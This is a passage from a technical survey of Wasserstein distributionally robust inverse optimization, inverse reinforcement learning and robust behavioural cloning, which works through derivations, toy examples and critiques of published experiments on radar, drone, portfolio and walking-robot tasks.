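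- qᵢ keeps the altered response feasible, and pᵢ keeps the altered signal possible. Like the γᵢ for a bounded support, they trade a lower λ for a charge on the remaining room.

The last condition prevents the adversary from gaining more than λ per unit of distance.

For conditional value-at-risk, the objective becomes τ + (1/α)(ελ + (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ), the right-hand side of the second condition becomes rᵢ + τ, and rᵢ must be non-negative. The bounded rationality loss adds δ to that right-hand side and requires τ ≥ 0. If some records are infeasible, the program needs an extra copy of pᵢ and qᵢ for losses below the threshold τ.

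The search space must exclude θ = 0, for instance by fixing the largest absolute entry of θ at 1. The resulting set is not convex, but it consists of 2n flat faces, where n is the number of entries in θ, so the observer solves one program per face and keeps the best result. If θ is known to be non-negative or close to a prior guess, one program is enough. With the 1-norm or ∞-norm, each program is linear.

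A companion theorem shows how to construct the worst distribution for any fixed θ. The construction splits each record into at most two parts, one for losses in the worst share α and one for the rest. Solving a convex program gives the weight and new position of each part, with every position feasible and the average distance moved at most ε. In the robot example with α = 1/4, the construction moves demonstration 4 from (3, 1) to (3, 2).

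### From choices to demonstrations

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues do not apply their theorem to Markov decision processes, so the translation here is a derivation and not a published result. The signal is the starting distribution ν, and the response is the occupancy measure ρ, with an entry ρ_t(s, a) for each time step, state and action. The feasible set consists of the non-negative ρ that satisfy the flow constraints

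Σ_a ρ₁(s, a) = ν(s),

Σ_a ρ_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ_t(s, a).

The expected return is linear in ρ, so the cost is too, with θ = −r. When the reward is linear in the features, θ is a linear function of the feature weights w, so w can replace θ in the program.

In this setting gᵢ has a familiar meaning. Its entries for the flow constraints give, up to sign, a value V_t(s) for each state, which is at least the return still obtainable from there. Its entries for the constraints ρ ≥ 0 give the return lost by taking action a:

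V_t(s) − r(s, a) − (average of V_{t+1} over the next states).

The condition θ = Wᵀgᵢ becomes the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of its successors. The suboptimality loss is the sum of the returns lost along the demonstration.

As written, the theorem assumes a point that satisfies every constraint with strict inequality, which is impossible here because the flow constraints are equations. The conclusion still holds because these constraints are linear, and duality for linear constraints requires only a feasible point. The multipliers on the equations may then have either sign.

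When actions have deterministic outcomes, a recorded walk is a feasible response. Its occupancy is 1 for the state-action pair it visits at each step and 0 elsewhere. If the ground metric is the sum of absolute differences in (ν, ρ), the distance between two walks is twice the number of steps at which they differ, plus 2 if they start in different states. Under the theorem, the adversary can also replace a walk with a mixture of walks. The distance from the original walk to the mixture is the average of its distances to the walks in the mixture, and the mixture's loss is the average of their losses, so mixtures give the adversary no advantage. The program therefore computes the exact worst case over distributions of feasible walks.

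When outcomes are random, a single walk usually violates the flow constraints, because a robot that slips one time in ten either slips or doesn't in any one walk. The theorem allows infeasible records, but a small ball may again be empty. The loss on a record can be negative, because a lucky walk may earn more than the best expected return. Averaging many walks into one occupancy vector gets closer to feasibility, but N is then the number of averages, not the number of walks, so a learner that averages its only four demonstrations has a single data point.

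The flow constraints also create a problem that normalising θ doesn't solve. A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so its suboptimality loss is zero on every feasible occupancy. The adversary can choose only among these, so the worst-case loss is zero at every radius and the constant reward is an optimal solution. The same holds for other rewards made up only of potential-shaping terms, if the terms cancel along the whole walk and the start is fixed. The potential can depend on the time step but must be zero after the last step. If the robot's features included the number of steps, which is always 4, the weights (0, 0, 1) would be optimal. The learner has to exclude such rewards through the choice of features or with a different loss.

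The convex method of Zhu and colleagues discourages constant rewards by maximising the gap between the observed action and the next best one. Given the complete optimal policy on a 16 × 16 grid, it computed a reward in 1.65 seconds, and the resulting policy agreed with the true one in 94% of states. The method requires the observed actions to be exactly optimal, so it is likely to return the zero reward if the demonstrator alternates between conflicting goals. The suboptimality loss allows departures from optimality but penalises them.

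### Quadratic and bilinear costs

The exact program depends on the loss being concave in the data. A quadratic cost such as x·Qx, with Q positive definite, is convex in the response, so the adversary must maximise a convex function. Its maximum lies at a corner of the feasible set, and a cube in 40 dimensions has over a trillion corners.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that even computing the worst-case loss for a given quadratic cost is NP-hard. Their proof uses a single record at the centre of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ and measures distances between distributions by root-mean-square distance. With a radius of √n, the ball contains every distribution on the cube, so the worst-case loss is the maximum of x·Qx over the cube, which is known to be NP-hard to compute. The proof relies on a very large radius, so it doesn't rule out efficient algorithms for small ones.

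A corollary extends the hardness to costs that are bilinear in signal and response, such as u·x. With demonstrations, this happens when the reward multiplies each visit by an entry of a map that the adversary can change, since the adversary then gains from changing the visits and the map together. As printed, the corollary also lists a single possible signal among its special cases, but with a fixed signal the cost is linear in the response and the worst case is easy to compute. So if the learner doesn't let the adversary change the signal, each demonstration has its own linear cost, and a version of the exact program applies again. This extension is also a derivation.

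For general quadratic costs, the paper gives a safe approximation, a convex program whose value is never below the true worst case. The program replaces the adversary's maximum with an upper bound from duality. It is a semidefinite program, meaning that it requires certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues.

Suppose the cost is x², the response lies between −1 and 1, and the only recorded response is 0. The loss and the squared distance are then both x². At ε = 0.5, the true worst case and the approximation are both 0.25. At ε = 2, the true worst case is 1, because x² cannot exceed 1, but the approximation is 4.

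After solving the approximation, the observer can test whether it was exact. If the cost function has no bilinear term and Q is positive definite, the solution passes when λ, now the penalty on squared distance, exceeds the largest eigenvalue of Q. The penalty then outweighs the cost function's curvature, so the adversary's net objective is concave and duality is exact. With a bilinear term, the observer checks a larger matrix that also contains that term's coefficients. In the reported experiments, solutions often passed when the radius was not too large. A solution can fail the test and still be exact, as at ε = 0.5 above, where λ equals the largest eigenvalue.

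The appendix gives a similar approximation for costs of the form θ·Ψ(x), where θ is non-negative and the features in Ψ are convex functions of the response. The approximation measures distance between feature vectors and lets the adversary choose any feature vector, even one that no response produces. Ψ must never increase distances, so that the new ball covers every change the original ball allowed. The norm penalty on feature totals uses the same relaxation whenever the real walks cannot produce every total.

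### What the experiments found

The main experiment for linear costs used 100 random problems, each with 50 signal variables, 50 decision variables and 10 records. The observer knew each cost weight to within 1. Each recorded response was chosen at random from those within 1 of the lowest cost. The test data contained 1,000 exact responses, and a well-chosen radius reduced suboptimality and predictability loss on this data.

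For the comparisons with other methods, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues chose the radius by five-fold cross-validation rather than from their theoretical guarantee. For each fold, they found which of eight radii between 0.0001 and 0.5 performed best on the held-out records. They then refitted the model to all the records, using the average of the five best radii.

The first competing method minimises the average first-order loss. For linear costs this is equivalent to using the suboptimality loss with ε = 0, so the comparison isolates the effect of the Wasserstein ball. With 50 signal variables and 50 decisions, robustness lowered the test suboptimality from 0.62 to 0.54. Over 25 combinations of problem sizes, the reduction ranged from about 12% to 28%. Robustness had a smaller effect on the predictability loss, which fell from 0.61 to 0.56 with 10 signal variables and 10 decisions. With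 50 of each, the change was too small to show in the rounded figures.

The second competing method minimises the predictability loss directly. It could be tested only with 10 signal variables and 10 decisions, and it found no feasible solution with more than 10 records. The robust method did better even on predictability loss, because with so few records, protection against overfitting mattered more than using the right loss.

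In another test, the agent settled for imperfect responses, and the observer had to predict them. The robust method used the bounded rationality loss with the correct δ. At the largest size it lowered the suboptimality measure from 0.17 to 0.12, but the first-order method was usually slightly better at predicting responses. Since only the robust method was given δ, this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the Wasserstein ball.

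The experiments with quadratic costs simulated a consumer who buys up to 5 units of each of 10 products, with 20 records per problem. Each cell in the table gives the suboptimality loss on test data, followed by the predictability loss.

| Imperfection | First-order loss, no ball | Suboptimality loss, no ball | Suboptimality loss, with ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal but feasible responses | 0.32; 1.3 | 0.086; 0.47 | 0.079; 0.39 |
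| Measurement errors of up to 0.1 | 0.092; 0.63 | Unbounded | 0.040; 0.24 |
| True utility not quadratic | 0.83; 2.8 | 0.62; 2.4 | 0.60; 2.2 |

Changing the loss accounts for most of the improvement over the first-order method in the first and last rows. Adding the ball lowers suboptimality by a further 8% and 3%, respectively.

The ball matters much more when measurement errors make some responses infeasible, much like a GPS trace that runs through a building. The ordinary fit then fails because the loss can become arbitrarily negative. The best radius was typically the smallest that kept the ball from being empty.

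### Criticism and later methods

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) shows that a cost with zero suboptimality loss can still lead to very bad decisions. In one version of its example, people choose amounts x₁ between 0 and 10 and x₂ between 0 and 2 such that x₁ + 10x₂ ≥ 10. Both goods have the same true price, so the cheapest choice is (0, 1). But people misjudge the prices, and about 6% of them choose (10, 0). Prices in the ratio 1 to 10 make both choices optimal, so the suboptimality loss is zero and the learner selects these prices. Every choice on the line between the two is then also optimal. If a system recommends one of them at random, people who follow it spend on average 5.5 times as much as necessary, and replacing 10 with a larger number can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

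According to Lin and colleagues, the Wasserstein-robust version doesn't help, because the same prices remain an optimal solution. They instead make the decision robust, rather than the estimate, by recommending the choice with the lowest worst-case cost over all cost vectors within some angle of the estimated one. They use held-out choices to set the angle so that, with a stated probability, these vectors include one under which the next person's choice is optimal. In the example, any angle between 0 and 90 degrees leads to the cheapest choice once there are enough records.

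Other authors make related objections. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the suboptimality loss as often tractable but without statistical properties. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) notes the risk of trivial solutions and adds that it is unknown whether minimising the average loss controls the error in decisions. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports a newer result by Kitaoka that bounds the expected suboptimality loss by a multiple of √(d/N), for d weights and N observations. The result assumes optimal actions, so it doesn't cover imperfect demonstrators.

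Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, address the trivial solutions by adding a distance to the loss. In terms of rewards, their augmented suboptimality loss for a demonstration with feature total Φ is

the maximum over available totals Φ′ of w·(Φ′ − Φ) + d(Φ, Φ′).

A reward now has zero loss only if each alternative is worse than the demonstration by at least the distance between them. For the robot's demonstration (4, 0), with the sum distance and totals between 0 and 4, the zero reward has a loss of 8, because the walk (0, 4) is eight units away and no worse. The weights (1, −1) have zero loss, because each unit of distance lowers the return by one. A constant reward also has a positive loss, so this change solves the problem with the flow constraints. The learner no longer has to normalise w or solve a separate program for each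 face.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues derive the loss geometrically. If any cost vectors explain all the data, they form a cone, and each record contributes to its boundary. The method picks the vector farthest from the boundary, which tolerates the largest change in the data before it stops explaining them. This gives robustness without a Wasserstein ball. In tests with noiseless data, this choice was among the most accurate and took 98 seconds to compute, while an alternative that guards against the worst possible true cost was less accurate and took 1,323 seconds. When the data are inconsistent, the augmented loss permits violations but penalises them. With a suitable distance and regulariser, it becomes maximum margin planning, an established way to learn planning costs from demonstrated paths.

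*Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2025) applies the suboptimality loss to single steps. The signal is the current state, the response is the action, and the learner fits a quadratic function whose minimiser is the action to take. The learner fits this function by solving a semidefinite program with one matrix constraint per recorded step.

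The method adds robustness earlier, when it improves the recorded actions. It infers from the recordings which disturbances, such as gusts of wind, the system experienced. A planner then recomputes each action against the worst disturbance sequence within a fixed distance of the inferred one. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, this problem has an exact convex form. The adversary again maximises a quadratic function, but over a single ellipsoid instead of a cube, which makes the maximisation easy.

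On a simulated drone, the method achieved low control costs with 3,000 samples, while conservative Q-learning, a standard alternative, needed about ten times as many to match it. But the new method used a linearised model of the drone, and conservative Q-learning used no model. With moderate robustness, the learned policy even beat a planner that was given the future disturbances. Dimanidis and colleagues attribute this to errors in the linear model, which the robust planner also guards against.

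Another experiment tested the loss alone on simulated walking robots, copying the recorded actions without the robust planner. With 5,000 samples from a one-legged robot, the method's final score was 45.9 and the best rival's was 50.9. With a million samples, the gap widened, with the method at 51.7 and the best rival at 84.7. On a two-legged robot, the method used 9,390 parameters, while the smallest rival used over 215,000.

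## When no finite convex program is known: adding worst cases one at a time

The exact program does not apply when the loss is not concave in the data. The learner can instead start with a few of the adversary's options and add others only if they would change the solution. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses this approach and is the most direct application so far of a Wasserstein ball to inverse reinforcement learning.

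### Finitely many unknowns, infinitely many constraints

Duality replaces the worst-case loss with a minimum over λ of λε plus the average of N suprema. If each supremum gets its own variable vᵢ, the robust problem becomes

minimise λε + (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ over θ, λ ≥ 0 and v₁, …, v_N,

subject to ℓ(θ, ξ) − λ·d(ξ, ξᵢ) ≤ vᵢ for every record ξᵢ and every ξ in the support.

A problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program. *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2017) proves that this one is equivalent to the robust problem if the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the data, and the support and the set of candidates θ are closed and bounded. The loss need not be convex or concave, and the data may include discrete quantities.

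The exchange method solves the program in rounds:

1. Solve the problem with only finitely many of the constraints.
2. For each record, find the data point whose constraint the current solution violates most.
3. Stop if no violation exceeds a tolerance δ. Otherwise add the violated constraints and return to step 1.

For example, suppose the robot can cross from 0 to 4 metres of grass, and in its only demonstration it crosses 1 metre. The learner predicts a length θ, and its loss is the squared error. The distance between two walks is the difference in metres of grass crossed, and ε = 0.5.

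| Round | Lengths with a constraint | θ | λ | Worst-case loss so far | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9, at 4 metres |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 | none |

Two constraints are enough to find the exact robust prediction, 1.5 metres. The adversary can reach the loss of 1.25 by moving a sixth of the probability to 4 metres. The lawn's length must be limited because squared error grows faster than distance, so on an endless lawn the adversary could raise the expected loss without bound.

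The first round gives a worst-case loss of 0, but the true worst case for θ = 1 is 1.5. A run that stops early therefore understates the worst case and provides no certificate. Once all violations are at most δ, raising every vᵢ by δ satisfies all the constraints, so the reported value plus δ is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Luo and Mehrotra prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds. Since the loss is continuous, a point that violates its constraint by more than the tolerance must lie at least some minimum distance from every point added before, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. The proof assumes that one solver finds the best solution in every round and another finds the largest violation to within a chosen accuracy. For a general quadratic cost, the second solver must still solve the same hard maximisation as before.

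Luo and Mehrotra have a faster variant for losses that are convex in θ. On robust logistic regression, it typically needed 20 to 50 searches for violations to reach five-digit precision, and took up to about 100 times as long as ordinary logistic regression. Researchers still use the same loop for other Wasserstein problems. *Sampled-Data Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Multiplicative Systems* (2026) adds only corners of the support, so the loop must end if the support has finitely many corners. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) proves that the loop ends after finitely many steps for constraints that must hold with a given probability.

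For demonstrations, the search for a violation can be a planning problem. Suppose actions have deterministic outcomes, there are finitely many states and actions, and the learner uses the suboptimality loss with the sum metric. The worst trajectory for demonstration i is then the feasible one that minimizes its return plus λ times its distance from the demonstration. Both terms are sums over time steps, so dynamic programming finds this trajectory exactly, even if the reward is a neural network. This follows from the definitions and is not a published result on demonstrations. With a neural network, however, the learner usually can't guarantee that it finds the best reward in each round, so the proof of finite termination no longer applies.

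### Inferring utilities from prices and purchases

In Snow and Krishnamurthy's 2024 paper, a target such as an aircraft observes M radars tracking it. At each time step t, the target's motion determines a probe vector α_t, and each radar responds with a signal vector β_t, which might describe its power output. The radars share a budget that limits the product of α_t with the sum of their signals to at most 1. The target tries to infer each radar's objective.

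Economists have long studied the same problem, with prices in place of probes and purchases in place of signals. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains the central result, Afriat's theorem. Some increasing utility function explains an agent's choices exactly when there are numbers u_t and m_t > 0 such that

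u_s − u_t ≤ m_t α_t·(β_s − β_t) for all time steps s and t.

Here u_t is the utility of the choice at step t, and m_t is the value of a little extra budget at that step. The inequality is easiest to understand for a smooth, concave utility. At the best affordable choice, the slope of the utility is proportional to the prices, so the right side is the change along the tangent at β_t. The inequality then holds because a concave function never rises above its tangents.

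A linear program can check whether such numbers exist. If they do, the function

U(x) = the minimum over t of u_t + m_t α_t·(x − β_t)

explains every observed choice. It is concave, so finitely many choices can never show that the true utility is not. It is also far from unique, because any increasing transformation of a utility leads to the same choices. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends estimating a set of utilities rather than a single one.

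The test fails, for example, if an agent with a budget of 1 buys one unit of good A when A costs 1 and B costs 0.5, then buys one unit of B when the prices are swapped. Each time, it could have bought the other good for half the money. The inequalities require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −0.5m₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −0.5m₂, and adding them gives a contradiction. Adding r·m_t to the right side of each inequality removes the contradiction once r reaches 0.5. The smallest sufficient r measures how far the data are from rational choice, in units of the budget. Noise in the recordings can make this r positive even when the agent is rational.

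*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) extends the test to groups. It defines coordination as Pareto optimality, meaning no radar can do better without another doing worse. Each radar has its own numbers u_t and m_t and its own set of inequalities. Since no inequality compares two radars, uncoordinated radars also pass if each maximises its own utility within a separate share of the budget.

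This model is simpler than a Markov decision process. The responses at one step do not affect the options at the next, so a trajectory is a series of separate choices made with the same utilities.

### A ball around one dataset

Let ψ contain all the numbers u_t and m_t, two for each radar and time step. For a dataset Φ of signals, let h(ψ, Φ) be the smallest r for which ψ satisfies all the relaxed inequalities. Snow and Krishnamurthy solve

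minimise over ψ: the supremum of E_Q[h(ψ, Φ)] over all Q within Wasserstein distance ε of Φ̂,

where Φ̂ is the recorded dataset, treated as a distribution with a single point. The adversary can change the signals but not the probes, which the target knows exactly. In the semi-infinite program, the distance between two datasets is the sum of the Euclidean distances between corresponding signals. Each round of the exchange method adds one complete dataset invented by the adversary.

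The theory assumes that the noise is bounded, that every u_t lies between −1 and 1, and that every m_t lies between a positive minimum and 1. The guaranteed maximum number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of time steps, but in the experiments the method finished within 10 rounds on average.

Writing out h shows what the ball can achieve. It is the largest value, over all radars and all pairs of steps, of

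(u_s − u_t)/m_t − α_t·(β_s − β_t).

Because the unknowns appear only in the first term and the signals only in the second, the Lipschitz constant of h in the signals is the length of the longest probe, whatever ψ is. If the signals have no upper limit, the worst case is h(ψ, Φ̂) plus ε times this length. This penalty is the same for every candidate, so the robust and ordinary problems have the same solutions, as they did for normalised linear rewards. Here too, the solutions may differ if there is an upper limit on what the adversary can change.

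The formula also suggests a simpler algorithm. For fixed λ, the adversary's best attack on each inequality doesn't depend on ψ. The constraints on ψ are therefore linear once v and λ are fixed, so the learner only has to search over these two numbers and solve a linear program for each pair. This shortcut and the constant penalty don't appear in the paper, but both follow from its definition of h.

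### Could a radius of 0.2 contain the true data?

The experiment used three radars, five time steps and two-coordinate signals. Snow and Krishnamurthy generated optimal signals from known utilities, added noise and compared the robust fit with a naive one, which uses any ψ attaining the smallest r on the noisy data. They measured error as the largest distance from a point on either the true or the estimated Pareto surface to the nearest point on the other. The radius was 0.2 and the tolerance was 0.1.

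| Method | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.0627 | 0.9012 |
| Robust | 0.0687 | 0.4624 |

The robust fit cut the worst-case error by 49% and raised the average error by about 10%. The paper gives no measure of spread. It describes both errors as averages over 100 simulations, so it is unclear what the worst case was taken over.

The ball almost certainly did not contain the true signals, so containing them is unlikely to explain the improvement. Each of the 30 recorded numbers has Gaussian noise with variance 1, and any result below 0.01 is raised to 0.01. This truncation can shrink downward errors but not upward ones. Counting only the upward errors, each recorded signal is an average of 0.71 from the true one, or about 10.7 in total for the 15 signals. The ball's radius would have to be more than 50 times as large to contain a true dataset at this distance.

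The true dataset is also extremely unlikely to lie within 0.2 by chance. This would require all 30 upward errors to be at most 0.2, which has a probability below one in ten million. The same bound holds if the distance is the Euclidean length of the vector of all 30 differences. The ball contains distributions that give the true dataset some probability, but at a distance of 10.7 that probability is at most about 2%.

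The lower worst-case error therefore comes from regularisation, not coverage. The ball's regularising effect is also limited. No probe is longer than 1.1 × √2 ≈ 1.56, so the adversary can raise the objective by at most 0.31, and the algorithm solves the problem only to within 0.1. Some of the difference between the methods may come from which of several nearly equivalent solutions each one returns.

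Gaussian noise also violates the assumption that the noise is bounded. Snow and Krishnamurthy justify this assumption on the grounds that any physical sensor has a limited range, which is reasonable for real recordings. But the robust penalty can depend on ψ only if the signals have an upper limit, and with Gaussian noise the simulated signals have none.

Recording for longer would not help the ball contain the true distribution. Each further time step adds three noisy signals and increases the average distance by at least 2.1, while the number of data points stays at one. The extra inequalities narrow down the utilities, but the radius needed for coverage grows in proportion to the number of steps. But if the ball is centred on many separate demonstrations, recording more of them brings the empirical distribution closer to the true one.

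### Coordinated drones

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, reverse the roles, so that a radar sends the probes and observes how a group of drones manoeuvres in response. The drones pursue their own goals but jointly limit how precisely the radar can track them. For standard tracking filters, the paper derives the shared linear budget from this limit.

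The robust program is the same as before, and the main addition is a statistical test for coordination in noisy data. If the drones coordinate, their true utilities satisfy the inequalities when r is at least the greatest value of α_t·(e_t − e_s), where e_t is the noise in a drone's response at step t. The analyst simulates the noise many times to see how large this value tends to be, and rejects coordination if the r computed from the data is too large for noise to explain. The probability of rejecting a group that does coordinate is then at most a chosen level. Unlike the robust fit, the test requires a known noise distribution.

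In simulations with 10 time steps, the test statistic strongly favoured coordination at every noise level when the drones coordinated. When they did not, more noise made false detections of coordination more likely. The uncoordinated drones responded at random, which makes them easier to recognise as uncoordinated than drones that each optimise within a separate budget.

For the robust fit, the experiment again used three agents, five steps and a radius of 0.2, but it raised the noise variance from 0.5 to 3. This time both errors fell, the average from about 6.0 to 5.1 and the worst case from about 6.5 to 5.7. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the utilities are different.

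With either method, the errors hardly changed as the noise variance rose sixfold. If the ball helped by containing the true data, a ball of fixed radius should help less as the noise grows. Its benefit stayed constant, which again suggests that it acts as a regulariser. Most of the error apparently comes from something other than noise.

The choice of utilities may be part of the reason. Two of the three, β(1)·β(2) and √β(1)·β(2), are not concave, although the theory assumes concavity. For both, doubling the budget more than doubles the attainable utility, so the exact optimum gives the entire budget to a single drone at each step. The true responses of the other two drones are then zero, and their recorded responses are only noise.

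### Several objectives and a nonconvex loss

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, Dong and Zeng have N separate decisions, so their ball is centered on the empirical distribution of those decisions. The decisions come from people who share objectives but weigh them differently. Investors, for instance, may agree on the expected returns and risks of stocks but differ in how much risk they accept. The learner tries to infer the parameters θ of the objectives without knowing anyone's weights.

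The loss is the squared distance from an observed decision y to the nearest Pareto-optimal decision under θ, which extends the predictability loss to several objectives. Since the full set of Pareto-optimal decisions is hard to describe, the learner samples K weightings of the objectives, computes the best decision x_k(θ) for each, and uses

ℓ(θ, y) = the minimum over k of ‖y − x_k(θ)‖².

This loss is generally not convex in θ, because the best decisions can depend on θ in complicated ways and the nearest one can change. If the objectives are strongly convex and the relevant sets are bounded, the loss is still Lipschitz in both θ and y, so Luo and Mehrotra's reformulation applies.

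Both steps of the exchange method are harder here than in the radar problem. Fitting θ requires binary variables to select the nearest x_k for each worst case, and every new worst case adds K more. Finding a violation requires maximising a nonconvex function of y. Dong and Zeng suggest using a global solver or splitting the search into K parts that run in parallel. For the split to be exact, each part must cover only the decisions y for which one particular x_k is nearest.

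They prove that the number of rounds is finite, with a bound whose exponent is the number of parameters plus N + 1, and remark that the actual number is much smaller. They also compare the learner's worst-case loss with the lowest achievable one, both taken over a ball around the true distribution. With high probability, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. This bound is the same for every radius, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

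The first experiment has two quadratic objectives, two decision variables and uniform noise of up to 0.25 in each coordinate. Over 10 repetitions, the robust method predicted new decisions better than the ordinary fit, especially when N was small. However, Dong and Zeng tried five radii between 0.0001 and 1 and reported results for the one with the lowest prediction error. The smallest radius leaves the ordinary problem almost unchanged, so this choice favours the robust method. In practice, a learner must choose the radius without seeing the test results.

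The second experiment infers the expected returns of four of eight stocks from 20 simulated portfolios. The method converged in 8 rounds, and its estimate of the best trade-offs between risk and return was closer to the truth than the ordinary estimate. The expected return is linear in the portfolio and so not strongly convex, so the method worked here outside the conditions of its theory. The only noise came from rounding each holding to the nearest thousandth. Approximating the Pareto set, the full range of best trade-offs, with only six sampled weightings probably caused more error than the rounding.

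## Imitating a policy under a worst-case distribution of states

A learner that only needs to act like the demonstrator can skip the reward and fit a policy directly. The Wasserstein ball is then around the distribution of recorded states and actions. This is difficult because the states reached in use depend on the policy itself.

### Behavioural cloning inside a Wasserstein ball

Suppose each data point is a state-action pair (s, a), the loss is |a − π(s)|, and the distance between two pairs is |s − s′| + |a − a′|. If π has Lipschitz constant L, changing a pair raises the loss by at most

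|a′ − a| + |π(s′) − π(s)| ≤ |a′ − a| + L|s′ − s| ≤ max(1, L) × the distance moved.

The usual Lipschitz bound on the worst case is therefore

worst-case loss ≤ average loss + ε·max(1, L).

If the support is unrestricted, the adversary can always add ε to the loss by moving the recorded actions away from the policy's choices, so the bound is exact whenever L ≤ 1. It is also exact for a linear policy of any slope, because the loss is then convex. A nonlinear policy that is steep only in a small region can have a worst-case loss below the bound. These claims follow from the definitions and are not published results on demonstrations.

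For example, a cart has to follow a painted line. Its offset s from the line doubles at every step unless someone steers, so s_{t+1} = 2s_t + a_t. The demonstrator steers with a = −2s, which returns the cart to the line in one step. Two demonstrations of two steps each, starting one metre to either side, give the pairs (−1, 2), (0, 0), (1, −2) and (0, 0). A learner that considers policies of the form a = −ks minimises

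|2 − k|/2 + ε·max(1, |k|).

When ε is below 0.5, the learner chooses k = 2, which matches the demonstrator. Above 0.5, it switches to k = 1. At ε = 1, for example, the worst-case loss is 1.5 for k = 1 and 2 for k = 2. No radius makes the learner choose k below 1, because lowering k past that point doesn't reduce the penalty. If the learner instead treats the recorded actions as correct and assigns infinite distance to changing them, the penalty becomes ε|k|, and the best choice above ε = 0.5 is k = 0.

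Neither of these robust policies can control the cart. With k = 1 the cart stays at its current offset, and with k = 0 the offset doubles at every step. This happens because the adversary can change the record (0, 0) to (1, 0), in which the cart is a metre off the line and the demonstrator does nothing. Guarding against such records makes sense if the position sensor may have misread. But if the cart had really been a metre off, the demonstrator would have steered back, so the recorded action is the wrong one to copy.

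*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to existing regularisers, which make a policy less sensitive to every change in the state. A robot should ignore clutter moving in the background but still respond when its target object shifts. The paper instead proposes a regulariser that compares how the policy responds to the same change at different states. This would give no reason to flatten the cart's policy, which is linear and so responds to a given change in the same way everywhere.

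### Limiting how sharply the policy reacts

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) limit L directly in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*. They address noise in the policy's observations during use, where each observation may be off by up to ε. They minimise the imitation error subject to an upper limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant. To enforce this limit in a neural network, they give each layer a trainable bound on the size of its weights and penalise the product of these bounds when it exceeds the limit.

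For small ε, they prove that noise lowers the discounted return by at most αLε. For policies that choose actions at random, α = R/(1 − γ)², where rewards lie between 0 and R. This bound is very loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100, but the bound is 10,000Lε, so it is informative only when Lε is below 0.01. In their CartPole experiment, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, a limit of 10 and noise of 0.1 would give a bound of at least 10,000 with the same γ.

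The experiments provide better evidence. Each policy was trained on 100 demonstrations from a trained expert. The table gives average returns without noise and under the most damaging kind of noise tested.

| Task | Plain cloning, no noise | With limit, no noise | Plain cloning, worst noise | With limit, worst noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3340 | 3330 | 889 | 1094 |
| Walker2D | 4378 | 4370 | 1394 | 2268 |
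| Humanoid | 5399 | 5313 | 2348 | 3548 |
| CartPole | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The limit reduces performance only slightly when there is little noise, and it improves performance considerably on two of the tasks. Returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 1,500 on Walker2D under the worst noise. Wu and colleagues also found that setting the limit too low makes the policy overly conservative and reduces its performance when there is no noise, as happened with the cart.

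### Perturbing the training data

A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, including at states far from the data. An alternative is to look for the adversary's changes near each recorded pair. In the dual form of the robust problem, the learner can fix the price of distance λ instead of optimising it, and search for the change z in the state that maximises

loss at (s + z, a) − λ‖z‖².

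A few steps of gradient ascent give an approximate answer. The learner then updates the policy on the changed data and repeats. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan suggest this form of adversarial training for their own robust loss. As with quadratic costs, the search is exact if λ outweighs the curvature of the loss. For smaller λ, the ascent may stop at a weaker attack and underestimate the worst case. The product of layer bounds usually overestimates how steep the network is, and so overestimates the worst case.

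Wu and colleagues compared their method with a related one that trains the policy to act similarly at a recorded state and at the most disruptive state nearby. On all four tasks, the related method's return under the worst noise was within 5% of plain cloning's.

### Errors that carry the learner to new states

So far, the Wasserstein ball has been centered on the distribution of the demonstrator's states. When the learned policy is run, its errors lead it to other states, and the radius needed to include the distribution of states it visits depends on that policy.

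Suppose the cart's learner ends up with a = −ks + 0.01, a small constant steering error. Both it and the demonstrator start on the line. The demonstrator stays there, so on the recorded states the loss is 0.01 whatever k is. The Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those the demonstrator visits is simply the learner's average offset:

| k | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
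|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 6.6 | 11,000 |

A radius of 0.02 covers the states of the first two policies at any horizon. The radius has to grow in proportion to the horizon for k = 1 and exponentially for k = 0.5. Enlarging the ball can make the learner's states harder to cover. In the earlier fit, raising ε above 0.5 moved the learner from k = 2 to k = 1, whose states no fixed radius covers at every horizon.

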